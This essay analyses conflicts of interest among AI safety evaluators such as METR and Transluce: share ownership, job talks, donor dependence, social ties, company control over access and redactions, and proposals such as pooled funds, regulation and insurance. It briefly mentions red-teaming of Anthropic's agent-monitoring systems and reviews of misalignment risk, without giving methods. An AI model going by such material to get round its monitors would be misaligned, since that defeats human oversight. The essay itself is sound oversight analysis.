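An evaluator whose staff own no shares may still need the audited company's permission to evaluate it again. The evaluator may depend on fees from that company or on donations from the company's shareholders, and its staff may have friends there or later work there. These ties are harder to deal with than shares because nobody can sell them, and some affect everyone at the evaluator.

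### The case against concentrating on shares

A rule that covered only shares would let an audit team keep working despite other conflicts of interest. Suppose the engineer sells her Anthropic shares and nobody else on the team owns any. Her director still hopes that Anthropic will invite the team back, and an early investor in Anthropic covers a third of the evaluator's costs. An old colleague has asked the engineer whether she would consider returning to Anthropic, and the lead auditor is a flatmate of someone on Anthropic's safety team.

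An evaluator whose staff own no shares may still need the company's money or goodwill. If it does, everyone on the team shares that conflict, including the director who decides what they will examine. A critic of rules against owning shares could argue that colleagues without shares can check a shareholder's work, but no colleague is free of the evaluator's dependence on the company. That dependence is also harder to end. An auditor can usually sell shares in a listed company within minutes, while an evaluator that loses its access has nothing left to evaluate. A report that truthfully states that nobody on the team owns shares may therefore win more trust than it deserves.

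This is a good reason to add rules but not to drop the rule on shares. An engineer with $830,000 of shares has far more of her own money at stake than a colleague whose employer might lose a grant. Shares are also easy to define and count, unlike friendships.

### Talks about a job

METR disclosed that someone who worked on its November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman uses this example to criticize AEF-1. A person in such talks may own no shares but hope to receive many if hired.

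An auditor who hopes to work for the company can have a stronger incentive to write a mild report than one who owns shares in it. If the job came with $1 million of shares, and a harsh report made an offer 10 percentage points less likely, she could expect to lose $100,000. In the earlier example, an expert with $3 million of shares lost $30,000 when a harsh report cut the price by 1%. But a company might be keener to hire someone who found a flaw its own staff had missed. The auditor probably can't tell which kind of company this is, and may decide that a mild report is safer.

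METR deserves credit for disclosing job talks that the checklist didn't ask about, but readers still can't tell whether the talks affected the audit. Evaluators could easily copy the rule that bars American officials from working on matters that affect a company while they negotiate for a job there. Staff would report a job approach as soon as they wanted to pursue it, and would leave the audit unless they turned the job down.

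A ban on owning shares would not cover an auditor who hopes the company will offer them a job next year. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this risk to that of regulators who later join the firms they oversaw. Barring auditors from joining a company for a year after auditing it would help, but it could also make specialists harder to recruit. Someone who had audited three of the six companies that signed the White House accord could not join half of them during that year, and the best candidates might choose to work for one of these companies instead of auditing.

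### Donors who own AI shares

Evaluators that refuse fees from AI companies need other funding, and much of the money available for AI safety comes from people who got rich from AI. Transluce reports that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves. The employees' donations were all unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that would give a donor editorial control.

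Dependence on AI shares could be higher than 38%, because Transluce counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. The figure would leave out an outside investor, or a donor who had left Anthropic a month earlier with all her shares.

A hypothetical evaluator with an income of $10 million a year and the same proportions would receive $3.2 million of it from Anthropic's staff. If a harsh report cut Anthropic's share price by 1% and donations fell by the same percentage, the evaluator would lose $32,000, which is unlikely to worry anyone. If the report offended the donors and they all stopped giving, it would lose the whole $3.2 million, a hundred times as much. The evaluator therefore has far more reason to worry about the donors' goodwill than about a small fall in the share price.

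There is no public evidence that any donor has made such a threat. Many donors give because they are worried about AI, and they might welcome a tough report on their own employer. Transluce is also now assessing OpenAI, whose staff gave it about a fifth as much as Anthropic's did. If Transluce publishes a harsh report, OpenAI's defenders can point out that Anthropic's staff paid for a third of its work.

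Donations can also disappear without any dispute. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab that studies methods for keeping AI systems under control, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept working by spending its savings. Its tax filing doesn't explain the drop, which may only reflect when large grants arrived. Even so, an evaluator whose income varies this much has good reason to keep its few big donors happy.

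METR is stricter about donations than Transluce. Its website states that it cannot accept donations from frontier AI company employees or at their direction, which rules out the kind of money that made up 38% of Transluce's revenue. But the stated ban doesn't mention investors. METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn backs. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. Either man may have sold or given away shares since then. Still, the stated ban would let METR accept a large donation from an Anthropic investor while requiring it to refuse a small one from an employee who owned less of the company.

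A cap would be a reasonable compromise for evaluators that can't afford to refuse all money from those with a stake in an AI company. For example, an evaluator could limit its combined income from everyone with a stake in any one AI company to 10% of its total income, counting former employees and investors as well as staff.

### What Moskovitz and Tallinn own

Critics of the evaluators often quote large figures for these investors' stakes, and some of the figures are better supported than others.

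In September the commentator Kevin Bass posted that Good Ventures Foundation, the charity of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock. He put the same stake at $500 million in early 2025 (Bass, 2026). Established reporting supports part of his account, since the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit that year. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at more than $1 trillion when it listed, so a $500 million stake could easily have grown past $7 billion.

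The claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Anthropic's prospectus is unlikely to confirm it, because US rules require a company to name only its directors, senior executives, owners of more than 5% and anyone selling in the offering. A stake of $7.7 billion would be well under 1%. The foundation's tax return would be better evidence than Bass's post, since private foundations have to list their investments.

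Even if Bass's figure is right, it doesn't follow that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, as he concludes. Moskovitz and Tuna's money reaches AI safety groups mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from it in 2022, and METR has since deliberately sought other donors, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

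Gyges traces a more recent connection through RAND, a research institute. METR's latest funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. A fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce METR's funding only if it first shrank the foundation's budget, then Coefficient Giving's grants, then RAND's programme.

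Anthropic announced that Tallinn was the lead investor in the round. The $124 million that writers often mention beside his name was the size of the whole round, so it doesn't show how much he invested or what he owns now. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also describes him as an observer on Anthropic's board. That article's numbers need some care, because it gives $336 million both as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011.

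Tallinn has a more direct connection to SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. The article names him as its main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its scoring method. Anthropic consistently comes first, which looks bad, but SaferAI has also repeatedly lowered Anthropic's score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic may simply be the best of a weak group. The article reports that no published conflict-of-interest policy could be found. Such a policy would help readers judge whether these ties affect the scores.

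Moving shares into a foundation solves only part of the problem, because people who depend on its grants know that the foundation can give away more if Anthropic does well.

### An evaluator with a competitor as a shareholder

If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, it could affect Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models in three ways.

First, Goodfire might try to please Anthropic, one of its shareholders, by being harsh about OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. This seems unlikely to matter much, because Goodfire also wants OpenAI as a customer and works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Second, Goodfire might be lenient towards Anthropic if it ever assessed the company. Third, OpenAI's confidential information might leak to Anthropic. Investors in young companies often negotiate the right to see internal accounts and plans, and sometimes a seat at board meetings, so OpenAI has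 more reason than the public to worry about what Anthropic could learn.

Goodfire could answer most of these questions in a short statement giving the size of Anthropic's stake, any board or information rights that came with it, and who at Goodfire may see OpenAI's material. A 1% stake with no special rights would matter little, but a board seat for Anthropic would be a good reason for OpenAI to choose another auditor.

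### Friends, spouses and shared offices

The people who build frontier AI and the people who evaluate it often studied, worked and lived together. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges thinks METR as a whole might have to do the same if accountants' rules applied to it.

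Some of the ties are by marriage. Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished, which would mean the investigator was not examining an organisation that their spouse helped to govern. A full answer would also include the date OpenAI first approached Christiano.

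AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both statements are true, but they don't make evaluators impartial about their friends. An evaluation organization can at least avoid assigning staff to audit the work of their close friends, partners and flatmates. For example, the lead who shares a flat with a member of Anthropic's safety team could audit Meta instead. If all the staff have such ties at every company, the organization should hire some people from outside the field, such as security testers and accountants who already do similar work elsewhere.

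### Payment and permission to return

METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic. It used free tokens, the units in which companies charge for access to their models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product, so an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent. Using them for the audit itself seems harmless, like an accountant using a desk in the client's office. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, and that work would slow if a company stopped supplying them.

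Auditors depend on AI companies more for access than for money, and refusing money doesn't reduce their need for access. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Nobody could do that without Anthropic's consent, and an evaluator that expects to ask again has a reason to avoid a quarrel.

Anthropic's power over METR's text has varied a good deal between projects. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then edit that summary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic block publication.

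| Date in 2026 | METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September | Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final version |
| 20 October | Review of Anthropic's account of misaligned behaviour | Could veto publication or redact anything | No redactions, and METR kept its conclusions |
| 5 November | Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

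The terms are clearly improving, but the table also shows that terms alone don't reliably predict how much a company will remove. Anthropic had the most power to remove material in October but removed nothing. In November it had less power but removed a lot, probably because METR had seen much more that would interest a competitor.

### Are the evaluators too close to the industry?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum and repeatedly found the same pattern. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which pay for organisations that describe themselves as independent evaluators. Staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.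 Bak-Coleman objects to this whole arrangement more than to any single tie within it.

Bak-Coleman argues that outsiders see one group of people checking itself. His examples include Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI, worked for a charity that funds AI safety and now runs Guidelight, a member of the forum. Another is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Neither career is improper, and experienced people in a small field would be expected to have worked at related organizations.

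Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test to these ties. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks its staff to write down every potential conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, that a charity with oil money funded the inspectors, and that the inspectors used to work for BP. Most people would trust those inspectors less. He expects some to reply that some of the billionaires have given their stakes to charity and that the former employees have sold their shares, but he answers that individual actions don't change the structure.

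The comparison with oil is fair about appearances but less fair about incentives. Many AI safety donors fear that AI could cause a global disaster, whereas oil investors rarely fund inspectors out of that kind of fear about oil. The donors' money could make evaluators too alarmed as easily as too friendly to AI companies. Bass argues that alarm also helps Anthropic, by making its products seem powerful and encouraging rules that suit it. It is hard to know which effect is stronger, so readers can't correct for the bias by assuming that every report is too kind.

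If past jobs and shared donors are enough to disqualify an evaluator, Gyges's argument would also rule out almost everyone who understands these systems, and the audits would go to people whose mistakes the companies could easily hide. His more practical request is that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. This would cost little compared with an audit, and an outsider would then judge how the conflicts look to a reasonable outsider.

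METR answers its critics mainly by pointing to its funding. It takes no money from AI companies, lists many donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. Transluce publishes the percentages that critics use against it, which a captured organisation would probably prefer to hide. These are good answers about money, but they don't address access, which METR can get only from the AI companies.

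### What critical findings prove

The best evidence in METR's favour is that it has publicly criticised Anthropic more than once. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and said it is difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys.

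The November criticism was more serious because it concerned what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less confident, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

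The difference mattered because twice the normal speed was an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

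These findings show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, which rules out the crudest accusation, that METR publishes whatever Anthropic wants. They also show that Anthropic will give METR access again afterwards, since Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR five months after the May review.

METR's critical reviews are limited evidence that it is fully independent, because a partly compromised evaluator would also publish some criticism to remain credible. Suppose an independent evaluator would find serious fault in six reviews out of ten, and a compromised one in three. A reader who thought the two equally likely, and then saw two reviews, both critical, should put the chance of independence at 80%. If the compromised evaluator would find fault in five reviews out of ten, that chance falls to 59%. Nobody knows the real rates, but a few critical reviews are weak evidence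 of independence if a compromised evaluator would criticize nearly as often as an independent one.

It is also unclear whether the November findings hurt Anthropic. METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and two weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public. An investor could have read the report as good news. A finding that Anthropic's security was poor, or that a planned release should wait, would be a much stronger test.

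People also often mistake a favourable review for evidence that someone has captured the evaluator. If METR's next review is favourable, the company may simply have done well. The most informative comparison would be between two evaluators with different donors and equal access to the same evidence. If METR and, say, a government institute independently reached the same verdict, either evaluator's ties would matter much less.

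### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Recusal can't solve the problem when everyone at an evaluator depends on the company being audited, so several proposals would change who hires evaluators. All of them would still need a rule on shares, because an auditor chosen and paid by someone other than the company could still own $3 million of its shares.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. Evaluators would no longer fear losing a particular client, but they would all depend on one fund paid for by the whole industry. They might hesitate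 to report that a safety method every company uses doesn't work. The fund would also shrink if its evaluators persuaded the companies to slow down, because contributions would be tied to investment. Fixing contributions several years ahead would avoid that.

They also want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as the auditors of listed British companies must. Rotation keeps evaluators from becoming too friendly with the company, but with so few evaluators in the field, it could replace a team that understands the company's systems with one that has to start again.

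A third party could also assign the auditors without running a fund. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested both ideas together on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors reported pollution far more truthfully than those whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories then polluted less. The trial is the most encouraging evidence for any of these remedies, but it changed several things at once, so it can't show the effect of random assignment alone, and measuring smoke requires less judgement than auditing an AI company.

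If someone other than the AI company assigned its auditors, auditors would want to please whoever made the assignments, and companies would lobby over who gets onto the list. Drawing names at random would remove some of the assigner's power, though the list would be very short. The company would also have to show its most valuable secrets to people it hadn't chosen, so it would probably demand a veto. Auditors who feared the veto would again have a reason to please the company.

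Gyges favors government regulation, with examiners whom a company can't send away. A law could give them access and taxpayers would pay them, which would solve the two problems that METR can't. But government leaders might not welcome an embarrassing report about a company if the government buys its models or regards it as a national asset in competition with China. Examiners may also hope for a better-paid job at the company. Under US law, senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they recently examined, and AI examiners would need a similar rule.

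AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance, which puts insurers' own capital at risk. This works well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI system causes $100 billion of damage, which makes the expected damage $1 billion a year. An insurer with only $2 billion to pay claims would expect to lose just $20 million a year, because it would go bankrupt and leave the rest unpaid. It could charge $30 million, make a profit on average and have little reason to inspect for anything worse than a $2 billion accident. Governments could require more capital or share the largest losses, but sharing them would weaken the insurer's reason to be careful.

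An insurer also has a reason to keep its findings private. If it published a report of a serious flaw, people harmed by the AI system could use the report to sue its client, and the insurer would have to pay. A law that relied on insurers would therefore need to make them report the flaws they found to a regulator, including those the client had fixed.
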